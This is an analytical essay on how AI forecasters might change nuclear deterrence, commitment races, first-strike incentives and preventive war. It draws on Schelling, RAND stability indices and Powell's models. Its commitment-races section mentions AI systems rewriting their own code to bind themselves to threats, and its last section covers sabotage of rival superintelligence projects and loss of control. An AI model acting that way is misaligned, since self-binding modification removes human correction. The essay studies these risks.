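Schelling's alternative was a threat whose outcome the person making it does not fully control. If two people are in a rowing boat and one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over", the other has little reason to believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the boat might then tip over even if nobody wants it to. Schelling also imagined a black box that spins a roulette wheel once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. Its owner cannot switch it off, and it stops only when the other side complies.

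Governments create similar risks when they put forces on alert, send troops close to a front line or fight a limited war. Each step makes it more likely that a false alarm, a panic or a local commander will start a war that neither government chose. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite trying not to. Such threats are attractive partly because they can fail without disaster. If a challenger ignores a one-in-twenty risk of total war, the chance of avoiding it is still nineteen in twenty.

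A forecaster should not weaken this kind of threat when the risk comes from true chance, because the owner of the black box wants the other side to know the odds, and no forecaster can predict the result of a fair roulette wheel.

Real crises are less random than roulette. Schelling pointed out that a government's decision may depend on who is in the room, whether officials have finished a particular study and who is acting on delegated authority. These factors look like chance to a rival who knows nothing about them, but a forecaster with enough information could predict some of them. It might find that a risk everyone had put at 5 percent was really 1 percent, which would encourage a challenger, or really 15 percent, which would make both sides more careful.

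### When a forecast strengthens a threat

Forecasts can also show that a defender will carry out its threat. Suppose the defender would fight over only one of the ten reefs. If the challenger cannot tell which one, it faces a 10 percent chance of resistance at each, so it tries to take all ten. It gets nine without a fight and has to fight over the other. With a perfect forecast, it would avoid that reef and there would be no fight.

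If a challenger could perfectly forecast what a defender would fight for, the defender would generally keep those things and lose the rest. This would help states whose rivals underestimate them, as Moscow underestimated Ukraine in 2022, and harm states that now protect places they would not fight for. The United States and other powers with many distant allies may be especially exposed, because they have promised to defend places that matter less to them than to the challenger.

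A forecaster might also reduce a resolute defender's need to prove its resolve. Schelling described a dilemma in which the evidence that makes a threat believable also helps the enemy defeat it. Sending troops to a disputed area shows that a state is willing to fight there, but it also reveals the troops' location to the enemy. If the challenger trusted a forecast of the defender's resolve, the defender would need fewer such displays. But the challenger would have to believe that the defender had not manipulated the forecast.

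### Defenders who leave the choice to chance

A defender could make itself harder to predict by choosing at random. Suppose it waits until a challenger moves, then uses a random device that gives the answer "fight" 21 percent of the time. Even a perfect forecaster can then only put the chance of a fight at 21 percent for each reef. The challenger's expected gain from a seizure is 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05, so it leaves all ten reefs alone, even though the overall chance of fighting is lower than the 30 percent in the original example.

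Another advantage Schelling saw in such threats is that they do less damage when they fail. Suppose keeping a reef is worth 1 to the defender, fighting is worth −4, and 30 percent of challengers will ignore any threat. Threatening to fight for certain is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a 21 percent chance of fighting is worth about 0.45 if it still deters the other 70 percent of challengers.

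If a challenger tests the threat over a reef that the defender does not value and the device answers "fight," the defender's leaders have strong reason to ignore it, and the forecaster can predict whether they will. If they would obey only half the time, the device has to answer "fight" 42 percent of the time to produce a real risk of 21 percent. Leaders who obeyed would also have to explain to their citizens that they had gone to war because of a random number.

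Secrecy is a further problem. Schelling warned that the opponent must not learn the result or see the preparations that follow from it. A defender that chose early and sent ships to two reefs would reveal which ones it planned to defend. If it waited for a challenge before choosing, it would need forces ready to defend all ten, which it may not be able to afford.

### Committing in advance

A state can also make it impossible, or at least very damaging, to stay out of a war. American troops in Cold War Europe served as a "trip wire", meant to convince Soviet leaders that a war there would involve the United States whatever American leaders wanted at the time. A good forecaster would make such a commitment more effective because it could distinguish the commitment from a bluff.

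Firm commitments require troops and money, and they can draw a state into wars it would rather avoid. A government that could no longer rely on vague promises would have to decide which ones to make firm and which to abandon. It might end up with fewer promises, each more likely to cause a war if a challenger misjudged it.

Some states have gone further and considered handing over the decision to retaliate. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Some American analysts want an AI-enabled "dead hand" for the United States, partly to make its nuclear threats more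 credible.

Such systems are meant for attacks that threaten a state's survival or its ability to retaliate. They are poorly suited to deterring small seizures, because any automatic threat might be carried out by mistake, and a machine fast enough to punish every minor intrusion would also be quick to punish false alarms. Schelling compared an automatic threat to a watchdog that sometimes bites people who are not trespassing.

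### Commitment races

If commitment is a good defence against a forecaster, each side may hurry to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger, mainly for future AI systems, using the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, both crash.

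The race to commit first is worst between players who care only about the consequences of their next move, not how the other side came to threaten them. They give in to any threat they believe, so anyone who can predict them gains by committing early. Kokotajlo argues that this pushes such players to commit before they have thought carefully about what to demand.

Baliga and Sjöström's survey includes a model of a similar contest between states. Each state can try to commit itself to a demand, for example by occupying disputed land, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If an attempt takes few resources, both states try, and war follows if both succeed. The probability of war is then q², or 25 percent if half of attempts succeed. Neither state has private information, so better forecasts of strength or resolve would not prevent this war. The survey's example is the Ohio River Valley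 in the 1750s, where Britain and France built forts and sent expeditions to support their claims. Local commanders clashed, and neither government felt able to back down, although neither had wanted war.

One objection is that intelligent players would foresee the crash and choose more sensible commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they will be under pressure to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. A second objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that they are more common where no authority can restrain the parties, and that an AI system could change its own code to bind itself more firmly than a person can.

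*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the time pressure. It argues that each side can avoid looking at the other's commitment, think for as long as it likes, and then demand a reasonable share. If both demand slightly too much, they can limit the punishment. In one example, two players who each claim 51 percent of a pie end up with 47 percent each, which is wasteful but not disastrous. A few days later, the author found a possible flaw. It may be better to give in to an opponent that committed without considering how anyone would respond, and if so, committing blindly can be a winning strategy.

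Others suggest refusing unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. If a fair share of $10 is $5 and someone demands $6, accepting slightly less often than five times in six leaves them with less than $5 on average. This works if both sides agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to agree. Conditional commitments, such as "I will demand 60 percent unless you have already done the same", do not remove the problem either. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, pointed out in April 2026 that each side may fear that the other will exploit the exception by demanding more. The group favours agreements that make conflict less destructive without changing what either side demands.

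Governments are less prone to these races than the AI systems in Kokotajlo's argument, because governments cannot rewrite their own motives, they care about past wrongs and their reputations, and they usually take weeks to move troops. Better forecasting might prevent some collisions, because a state that saw its rival's commitment coming could avoid making an incompatible one. But the state could also use the warning to commit first. A government that expects its rival to occupy an empty island next month has a reason to occupy it this week.

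## How a forecast of attack changes the incentive to strike first

A nuclear power that expects its rival to launch missiles next week has a much stronger motive to act early than one that expects its rival to occupy an island. Destroying some of those missiles on the ground could save millions of lives, but a strike based on a mistaken forecast would needlessly start a nuclear war. Whether a forecast would tempt a government to strike depends on how much harm it could prevent by going first and how often its forecaster gives false alarms.

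### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, the homeowner may think that the burglar thinks so, and either might fire first in self-defense. Schelling asked whether two nuclear powers that both preferred peace could frighten each other into war in the same way.

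Governments were already worried in the 1950s that a false warning of attack could start a war. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) recounts that by late 1957 the US Air Force was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, so that a surprise attack would not catch them on the ground. This made it possible for bombers to take off by mistake. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how American bombers responding to a false alarm might meet Soviet bombers over the Arctic, leading each side to conclude that a real attack had begun.

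In Schelling's first model, each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side has a known probability, P, of attacking when it should not, through madness or error. If the rival would attack only for those reasons, attacking it is worth 0.5(1 − P) on average and holding back is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P, so attacking is better once P exceeds 50 percent.

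In this model, small fears do not reinforce each other and grow, although Schelling had expected them to. If P is below 50 percent for both sides, neither attacks on purpose, because each can work out that the other won't, and further rounds of "he thinks I think" change nothing. If P is above 50 percent for either side, both attack. Schelling concluded that either the risk of war stays at the original chance of madness or error, or war becomes certain.

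### The strike threshold and the RAND index

The same comparison is easier to use when written as losses. Suppose peace brings no loss, war after striking first brings a loss of S, and being struck first brings a loss of D. If the rival will attack with probability p, the expected loss is pD from waiting and S from striking. Striking first therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than S/D. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, an early RAND Corporation paper, Ellsberg (1960) set out a similar choice between "strike" and "wait", with a critical probability at which a government would be indifferent between them.

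If both sides' forces are secure, the enemy can still retaliate with most of its weapons after a first strike. A government's losses in a war might be 80 units if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first, so striking first would make sense only if it thought an attack was at least 80 percent likely. If both sides' forces are vulnerable, striking first might reduce its losses to 20 units, and the threshold falls to 20 percent.

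RAND, a research organisation that worked closely with the US Air Force, turned this comparison into a way of judging nuclear forces. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, weighed the cost of striking first against the cost of waiting and perhaps being struck. The index for each side is the ratio of the two:

cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first

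A value near 1 means striking first saves almost nothing, and a value near 0 means it saves almost everything. Multiplying the two sides' ratios gives a single figure for the pair.

To calculate the costs, models of this kind estimate how much of a country the enemy's warheads would destroy. With about 1,000 valuable targets, n warheads destroy a share of 1 − e^(−n/1000), because later warheads increasingly hit targets that earlier ones have already destroyed. Suppose a country that is struck first would be hit by 2,300 warheads, which would destroy 90 percent of its targets. If it struck first and 1,200 enemy warheads survived to retaliate, it would lose 70 percent, and its ratio would be 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. If only 200 survived, it would lose 18 percent, and its ratio would be 0.20. For two identical countries, the combined index would be about 0.60 in the secure case and 0.04 in the vulnerable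 one. (Fuller versions add a term for how much the leader minds leaving the enemy undamaged.)

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s. They warned that cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability, because the types of weapon and where they were based mattered more than the total. Canavan, in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, used the same ratio and found that stability improves when each missile carries fewer warheads. A missile with ten warheads is an attractive target because one or two attacking warheads can destroy all ten. According to Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, nationwide missile defences also generally reduced stability, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

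Each side's ratio is the same as S/D, so the index shows how likely an attack would have to be before striking first made sense, not how likely an attack is. Yet RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, the main report on the method, defines stability by whether each superpower perceives the other as having a motive to strike. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) also considers the beliefs that could lead a leader to strike, including the belief that total war is inevitable and imminent. An AI forecaster could create or remove such a belief within minutes, even if the weapons stayed the same.

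### What an alarm is worth

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to forecast a Western nuclear strike through Operation RYAN, an intelligence programme that looked for signs of one. More recently, the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested AI systems that predict enemy attacks (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, "war"*).

Suppose that in a tense week there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival will attack. A forecaster gives an alarm before 99 percent of attacks, but also in 1 percent of weeks without an attack. In 100,000 such weeks there would be 100 attacks, 99 of them with an alarm, and about 999 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only a 9 percent chance of attack (99 out of 1,098), too low to justify a first strike even for a state with vulnerable forces. If the forecaster gave false alarms in only 0.1 percent of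 weeks without an attack, there would be about 100 false alarms, and an alarm would mean about a 50 percent chance of attack. This is above the 20 percent threshold for vulnerable forces but below the 80 percent threshold for secure ones.

The table shows how many wars would occur in 100,000 such weeks if one government had a forecaster and struck first whenever an alarm put the risk above its threshold.

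| False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after an alarm | Wars if forces are vulnerable | Wars if forces are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecaster | n/a | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 9% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3% | 25% | 400 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 110 | 110 |

When forces are vulnerable, as in the earlier bargaining example, the worst forecaster is one just reliable enough to act on, but a self-interested government would still use it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, three of every four pre-emptive strikes would hit a country that was not going to attack. The government's total losses over the 100,000 weeks would nevertheless fall from 10,000 to about 8,100, because it loses so much less in a war when it strikes first than when it is struck first. These figures exclude the losses of the country it attacks.

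When forces are secure, a forecast of attack has to be more reliable to justify striking first. If striking first made sense only when the probability of attack was above 80 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 4,000. If striking first reduced losses from war only from 100 to 98, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 49,000, and no government could collect enough comparable weeks of data to confirm it. Whether forces will remain this secure is disputed.

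A forecaster can also calm a crisis when it gives no alarm. If it detects 99 percent of attacks, the chance of an attack in a week without an alarm falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. The benefit is greatest when a government is already frightened. Without a forecaster, a government with vulnerable forces that saw a 25 percent chance of attack would strike, because that is above the 20 percent threshold for striking first. With a forecaster that has a 1 percent false alarm rate, it would strike only after an alarm, and the chance of war would fall from certainty to about 26 percent. The same forecaster that could cause wars during ordinary tension could therefore prevent them in an acute crisis.

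How reassuring a week without an alarm is depends on how well a rival can hide its preparations. If the forecaster detected only half of attacks, a week without an alarm would lower the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

### When both sides have a forecaster

Each government must also fear that a rival with its own forecaster might attack because of a false alarm. Suppose A and B both have vulnerable forces and a forecaster that detects 99 percent of coming attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of cases where no attack is coming. Each knows this about the other, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking for reasons of its own.

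In the first round of reasoning, A sees that an alarm means a 9 percent chance of attack. This is below its 20 percent threshold, so A decides not to strike on an alarm. In the second round, A works out that B has made the same decision. B's forecaster therefore gives A no reason to change its estimate. Further rounds change nothing, as in Schelling's first model.

But suppose A starts out believing that B's generals will strike on any alarm. B's forecaster gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, so A's estimate of the chance that B will attack rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent. An alarm on A's own system now means a 52 percent chance of attack, because the system may have detected B preparing to strike in response to a false alarm. In the second round, A decides to strike on any alarm. In the third, B works out what A has decided, and the same arithmetic gives B a reason to strike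 on any alarm, even if B had no such plan at first.

If A thinks there is even about a 15 percent chance that B would strike on an alarm, A's best policy is to strike on alarms too. Once both sides follow this policy, the chance of war in a given week rises from 0.2 percent to 2.2 percent.

If both sides have forecasters that give false alarms only 0.1 percent of the time, both governments act on alarms from the start, because an alarm means a 50 percent chance of attack even if the other side would never strike out of fear. The weekly risk of war is then 0.4 percent, which is twice the risk without forecasters but much lower than if both sides acted on alarms from the less reliable forecasters.

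Secure forces stop this process. Even if A were certain that B would strike on any alarm, an alarm on A's system would mean a 52 percent chance of attack with the less reliable forecaster and about 67 percent with the more reliable one. Both are below 80 percent, so A would wait. B could work this out and would have less to fear.

The danger also depends on whether a forecaster can detect a strike ordered in haste. A government that plans an attack for weeks moves fuel, recalls officers and sends messages, but one reacting to an alarm may leave few traces. If A's forecaster detected only one in ten of these hasty strikes, the chance of attack after an alarm would be about 17 percent even if B struck in response to alarms, and A would hold back. A forecaster that was good at predicting long-planned wars but poor at predicting hasty strikes would be less likely to start this cycle.

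### Raising and lowering the alarm level

Real forecasters give probabilities, and a government has to choose how high a probability should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Schelling's second model deals with this choice, using the example of early-warning radar, where a nervous operator is less likely than a cautious one to miss a bomber but more likely to mistake a seagull for one.

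In this model, each side watches how likely the other is to attack by mistake and adjusts its own system in response. If A becomes more nervous, B usually has reason to become more nervous too. Suppose each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point the other adds. If a shock adds one point to A's chance, B adds half a point, then A adds a quarter, and so on, until A's chance has risen by 1.33 points in total and B's by 0.67. If each side instead added 1.2 points for every point the other added, each rise would be larger than the last. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two response rates is less than 1.

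Fear can therefore grow gradually, unlike in the first model, because each government is deciding how much risk of accidental war to accept to reduce its risk of being surprised, rather than whether to go to war. Neither counts the danger its choice creates for the other. Two identical rivals would both be safer if they accepted fewer false alarms. Schelling showed that if they value peace more than a successful surprise attack, their best bargain might be to have no warning systems.

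Such a bargain would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can see a radar station, but not how much evidence its owner will demand in an emergency. An AI forecaster would be even harder to inspect, since a government could change its alarm level by editing one number.

Schelling thought it might be easier to improve the equipment. A rich country could buy better warning systems for a poorer rival, or visibly limit its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared rivals to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him. But he warned that some improvements would lead governments to accept more false alarms.

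Sharing forecasts could also help. In the example where A suspects that B strikes on alarms, an alarm on A's system means a 52 percent chance of attack. If A could verify that B's forecaster had given no alarm, it could rule out a strike by B in response to a false alarm, and the chance of attack would fall back to 9 percent. That is below A's threshold, so A would not strike first. Verification would be difficult, however, because a government planning a surprise attack would also want to show its rival a reassuring forecast.

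### When a first-strike advantage does not lead to war

A government may never strike first even if it has something to gain by doing so. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) accepted that a pre-emptive strike could seem "the least of evils" if war looked likely enough, even when the enemy could still inflict terrible damage in return. But he constructed hypothetical crises in which nobody ever struck, although striking first had an advantage. He argued that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, and that stability depended on how several conditions interacted.

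The stability of a crisis can depend on the number of rivals. In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of the 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, Powell shows that a crisis among M nuclear powers is completely stable if the threshold for striking first is above (M − 1)/M and his other conditions hold. That bound is one-half for two powers and two-thirds for three.

For two powers, the figure of one-half follows from the fact that at most one side can strike first. If A and B have the same information, they cannot both think the other is more than 50 percent likely to strike first. If the threshold is above 50 percent, at least one of them therefore has no reason to strike. The other can work this out and has no reason to strike either.

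Secret forecasts weaken this reasoning because the two governments no longer have the same information. If both forecasters raise an alarm, A and B can each reasonably believe that the other will probably attack. With three or more powers, there are also more rivals that might act on a false alarm and more pairs that would have to share their forecasts.

The calculation of when to strike also leaves out a government's options other than striking and waiting. Suppose A's forces are vulnerable and an alarm means a 50 percent chance of attack. A would lose 50 on average by waiting and 20 by striking first. If A could end the crisis with a concession worth 10, it should do that instead. A good forecast might then lead to a settlement, and better warning would give diplomats more time to arrange one. But a rival that knew A would make concessions after an alarm could fake preparations for war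 to obtain them.

These alternatives are less useful when leaders cannot control what happens next. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) distinguishes crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. Forecasts of attack are likely to be most dangerous where the incentives are strong and control is weak. In such a crisis, a government warned of an attack has reason to doubt that its rival could stop it, even if the rival wanted to.

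### RAND's early warning about AI

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) was published well before language models became good forecasters. It reported on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with AI researchers and nuclear specialists. Much of the discussion was about AI that could find missiles and submarines, but participants also considered systems that would advise leaders on escalation without controlling any weapons. Geist and Lohn thought AI could do at least part of this job by 2040.

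Participants saw arguments for and against using an AI adviser. A reliable one could reduce human error and make each side's actions easier for the other to interpret. But governments might adopt one before it was ready, and an enemy might corrupt its training data or feed it false evidence. Some participants doubted that AI would ever interpret the signs of nuclear escalation better than people unless it could also outperform them at everything else. Their doubt is less convincing given AI forecasters' success on public tournament questions, though those questions are much easier to study than secret preparations for nuclear war.

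Geist and Lohn also argued that a system for tracking an enemy's missiles could be destabilising if the enemy merely believed it worked, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than an effective one. Forecasters of attack could have similar effects. The 0.3 percent false-alarm rate in the table causes more wars than a much higher or much lower rate. A can also become dangerous if it believes there is a 15 percent chance that B acts on alarms, even if B has no forecaster.

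The workshops collected expert opinion, so they are better evidence of which risks specialists took seriously than of how likely those risks are. The arithmetic gives stronger support to Lohn's comment in RAND's press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), that there may be pressure to use AI before it is mature. A government with vulnerable forces could reduce its own expected losses by acting on a forecaster whose alarms were usually false.

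### Can a forecast make an attack "imminent"?

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers think this means a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many others accept that it may act first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

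More permissive interpretations also consider how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do and whether the state will have another chance to stop it. A forecaster could provide evidence on all three. Erskine and Miller cite the legal scholars Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, who wrote in 2019 about AI in decisions to use force, including systems that respond automatically to an attack and systems that inform human leaders. Erskine and Miller expect existing AI systems to contribute more directly to these decisions soon, and note that most debate about military AI is still about how states fight rather than whether they go to war.

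An accurate forecast would not by itself satisfy the traditional test for striking first. A rival may have already ordered an attack that will begin in an hour, or it may not have decided yet but be 90 percent likely to attack next month. In the second case, the rival's leaders could still decide against attacking, and there is usually time to negotiate, issue a warning or move forces out of danger. A strike would then be hard to describe as a last resort, even if the second forecast was better supported than the first.

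The law also doesn't specify how probable an attack must be before a state may strike first. Suppose an alarm means a 50 percent chance of nuclear attack within the hour. A government might argue that waiting for more certainty would be reckless when millions of lives were at risk. But if states struck on every such alarm, half of their acts of "self-defence" would be against countries that had not been about to attack them. The more destructive the feared attack, the easier it would be to justify striking on a low probability, so striking first would be easiest to justify when the feared attack was nuclear.

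The UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. A government that relied on a secret forecaster might be unable to explain its evidence without revealing its sources, or to explain the forecast at all. A successful pre-emptive strike would also remove the best test of the forecast, which is whether the attack comes.

The law can affect what governments expect of each other in calmer times, even if many would probably worry more about survival than legality once an attack was forecast. If states agreed that an alarm from a good forecaster justified a first strike, each would have more reason to think that its rivals would strike after an alarm. Even a modest suspicion that they would could make a state's own alarms worth acting on.

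## How forecasts of future power feed preventive war and arms races

Long-range forecasts can also cause wars. A government that expects a rival to overtake it may choose to fight while it is still ahead, even if the rival has no plan to attack. This can happen even when the forecast is correct and both governments believe it.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A rising state could try to prevent a preventive war by promising not to exploit its future strength. Fearon explains that this may fail because no higher authority can hold a state to its word. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, says that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

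Suppose states A and B have to divide a stake worth 1 in this decade and another worth 1 in the next. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, the winner would take both stakes, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. War today is then worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B. If there is no war, B offers A a share of the stake in each decade.

If the balance of power stays the same, A and B can reach a deal. A war next decade, over one stake and at half the cost, would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A. B can offer A 0.7 in each decade, which gives A the same 1.4 it would get by fighting now. But if B's growth will cut A's chance of winning to 0.1, a war next decade would be worth nothing to A, so B will offer it nothing then. B can give A at most the whole of today's stake, which is worth 1. That is less than the 1.4 A expects from war, so A attacks. The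 0.7 deal would have given A the same 1.4 and left B with 0.6 instead of 0.2, but B cannot commit itself now to giving A 0.7 next decade.

Now suppose nobody knows whether the shift will happen, and its probability is s. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.7(1 − s) to A, so A attacks when s exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. At 30 percent, peace can be worth up to 1.49, so there is no war. With a perfect forecast, A would know whether the shift was coming and would attack in the 30 percent of cases in which it was. At 50 percent, peace is worth at most 1.35, so A always attacks without a forecast. With a perfect forecast, it would attack only when the shift was coming, so the risk of war would fall by half.

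A perfect forecast removed the risk of war when the problem was a rival's hidden resolve, but in this example it can only lower that risk to the probability of the shift. If that probability is 30 percent, a forecaster that is right 80 percent of the time leads to war in 38 percent of cases, and making it perfect would prevent only about a fifth of those wars. A does not benefit from the forecaster, because B's offers leave A with 1.4 on average with or without it, while B's average falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The two governments might like to agree not to use the forecaster, but A could not prove that it hadn't used it.

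### How large a shift has to be

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. War follows when the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by keeping the peace. In the example, B could secure 0.2 by fighting today and 0.8 by fighting next decade, an increase of 0.6, while peace saves 0.4.

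Powell also works through Fearon's version, in which the states bargain indefinitely and the declining state makes the offers. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the states are patient, the declining state attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the stake, and about 43 points if it would destroy three-tenths. If war would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough.

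Nuclear powers with secure forces should therefore have little reason to start a preventive war, even if their forecasters predict decline, as long as they expect a future war to be ruinous too. A declining state can keep something in later bargaining because its stronger rival would rather make concessions than fight. If the rival could win with almost no losses, it would have no reason to concede anything. The most dangerous forecast for a nuclear power would thus be that its rival will soon be able to disarm it without suffering retaliation.

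Powell describes another route to war, which does not depend on a sudden shift in power. A state must keep buying weapons to deter an attack indefinitely, and it may prefer to fight if a war that removes the threat would cost less. A credible forecast of a fifty-year arms race could therefore make war look cheaper.

### Forecasts of what a rising state wants

A rival's growth is a threat only if the rival would use its power aggressively. Suppose state B has a 60 percent chance of overtaking state A, and a 50 percent chance of exploiting its advantage if it does. A faces a 30 percent risk and keeps the peace. If a forecaster revealed that B would exploit its advantage, the risk would rise to 60 percent and A would attack. If the forecaster revealed that B would not, A could stop worrying.

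*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. Its best policy may be limited containment, which makes friendly behaviour more believable by reducing the reward for faking it. In this model, even a large shift in power leads to preventive war only when the declining state knows that their goals are incompatible. Better forecasts of the rival's intentions could give it that knowledge.

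Powell's main historical case is Britain in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior Foreign Office official thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but that it was too early to conclude that it was. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to find out what would satisfy Hitler. When Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

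Learning more about Hitler made war more likely, but that doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge was harmful. An accurate forecast in 1936 might have led Britain and France to fight Germany while it was weaker, and that war could have been less terrible than the Second World War.

### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

Germany's decisions in 1914 are the best-known case of a long-range forecast contributing to war. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan, building railways towards its western border with French loans, and planning a much larger army by 1917. Germany's foreign secretary later recalled Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, telling him that spring that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. Moltke wanted a preventive war while Germany could still win.

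Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1954 that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer put more weight on Germany's ambition to become a world power. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among leaders in several capitals, who misread one another. Moltke's view also does not show why the civilian government took the risks it did, since the chancellor may have hoped Russia would stay out.

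Moltke's forecast of Russia's armament was reasonable, but he gave less attention to its political weakness. The Russian state collapsed in 1917. The war helped cause the collapse, so nobody can know how strong Russia would have become without it.

The generals also needed a forecast of how a war would go. In the two-decade example, if A's chance of winning today were below 0.6 instead of 0.8, war would be worth less than 1, and A would keep the peace even if it were certain to fall behind. A forecaster that is good at projecting economies and armies but poor at predicting wars could therefore be especially dangerous, because it would confirm a government's fear of decline without correcting its hopes of a quick victory.

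### When the rising state chooses to rise

Russia could hardly have stopped its population and economy from growing, but many other shifts in power happen because a government decides to build something, such as a nuclear weapon. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts are of this second kind, and that better information about them reduces the risk of war instead of raising it. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the rival may miss it, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

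In the two-decade example, suppose the shift happens only if B secretly arms. If A does not notice, B keeps 0.3 today and takes everything next decade, for a total of 1.3, compared with 0.6 if it does not arm. If A notices in time, it attacks, and B gets 0.2. If we ignore the price of the weapons, arming stops being worthwhile for B once A has about a 64 percent chance of noticing in time. A forecaster that raised A's chances above that level would prevent both the arming and the war.

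If A's forecaster can raise false alarms, B will sometimes arm, and A will sometimes attack when B has not armed. This is because if A were sure that B never armed, it would dismiss every alarm as false, and B could then arm safely.

A forecast of growth that nobody can stop thus tends to provoke war, while a forecast of a weapons programme can discourage the programme. AI development has features of both, because a government can restrain a secret military project but may be unwilling to stop commercial research that its economy depends on.

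### Sabotage of rival AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the logic of preventive war to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no great power would let a rival build it unchallenged, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect governments to sabotage the most threatening projects, and hope that the prospect of sabotage will deter states from starting them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

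Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering with a system's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, to missile strikes and to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Cold War precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the threat of sabotage as a possible default, and notes that it might be enough to persuade states to avoid provocative projects.

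The commitment problem could be unusually severe in this case. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a state with a decisive advantage could break any earlier agreement without fear of punishment. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain such an advantage. Rivals might gladly accept its success if it could guarantee to share the benefits, but nobody knows how it could give that guarantee.

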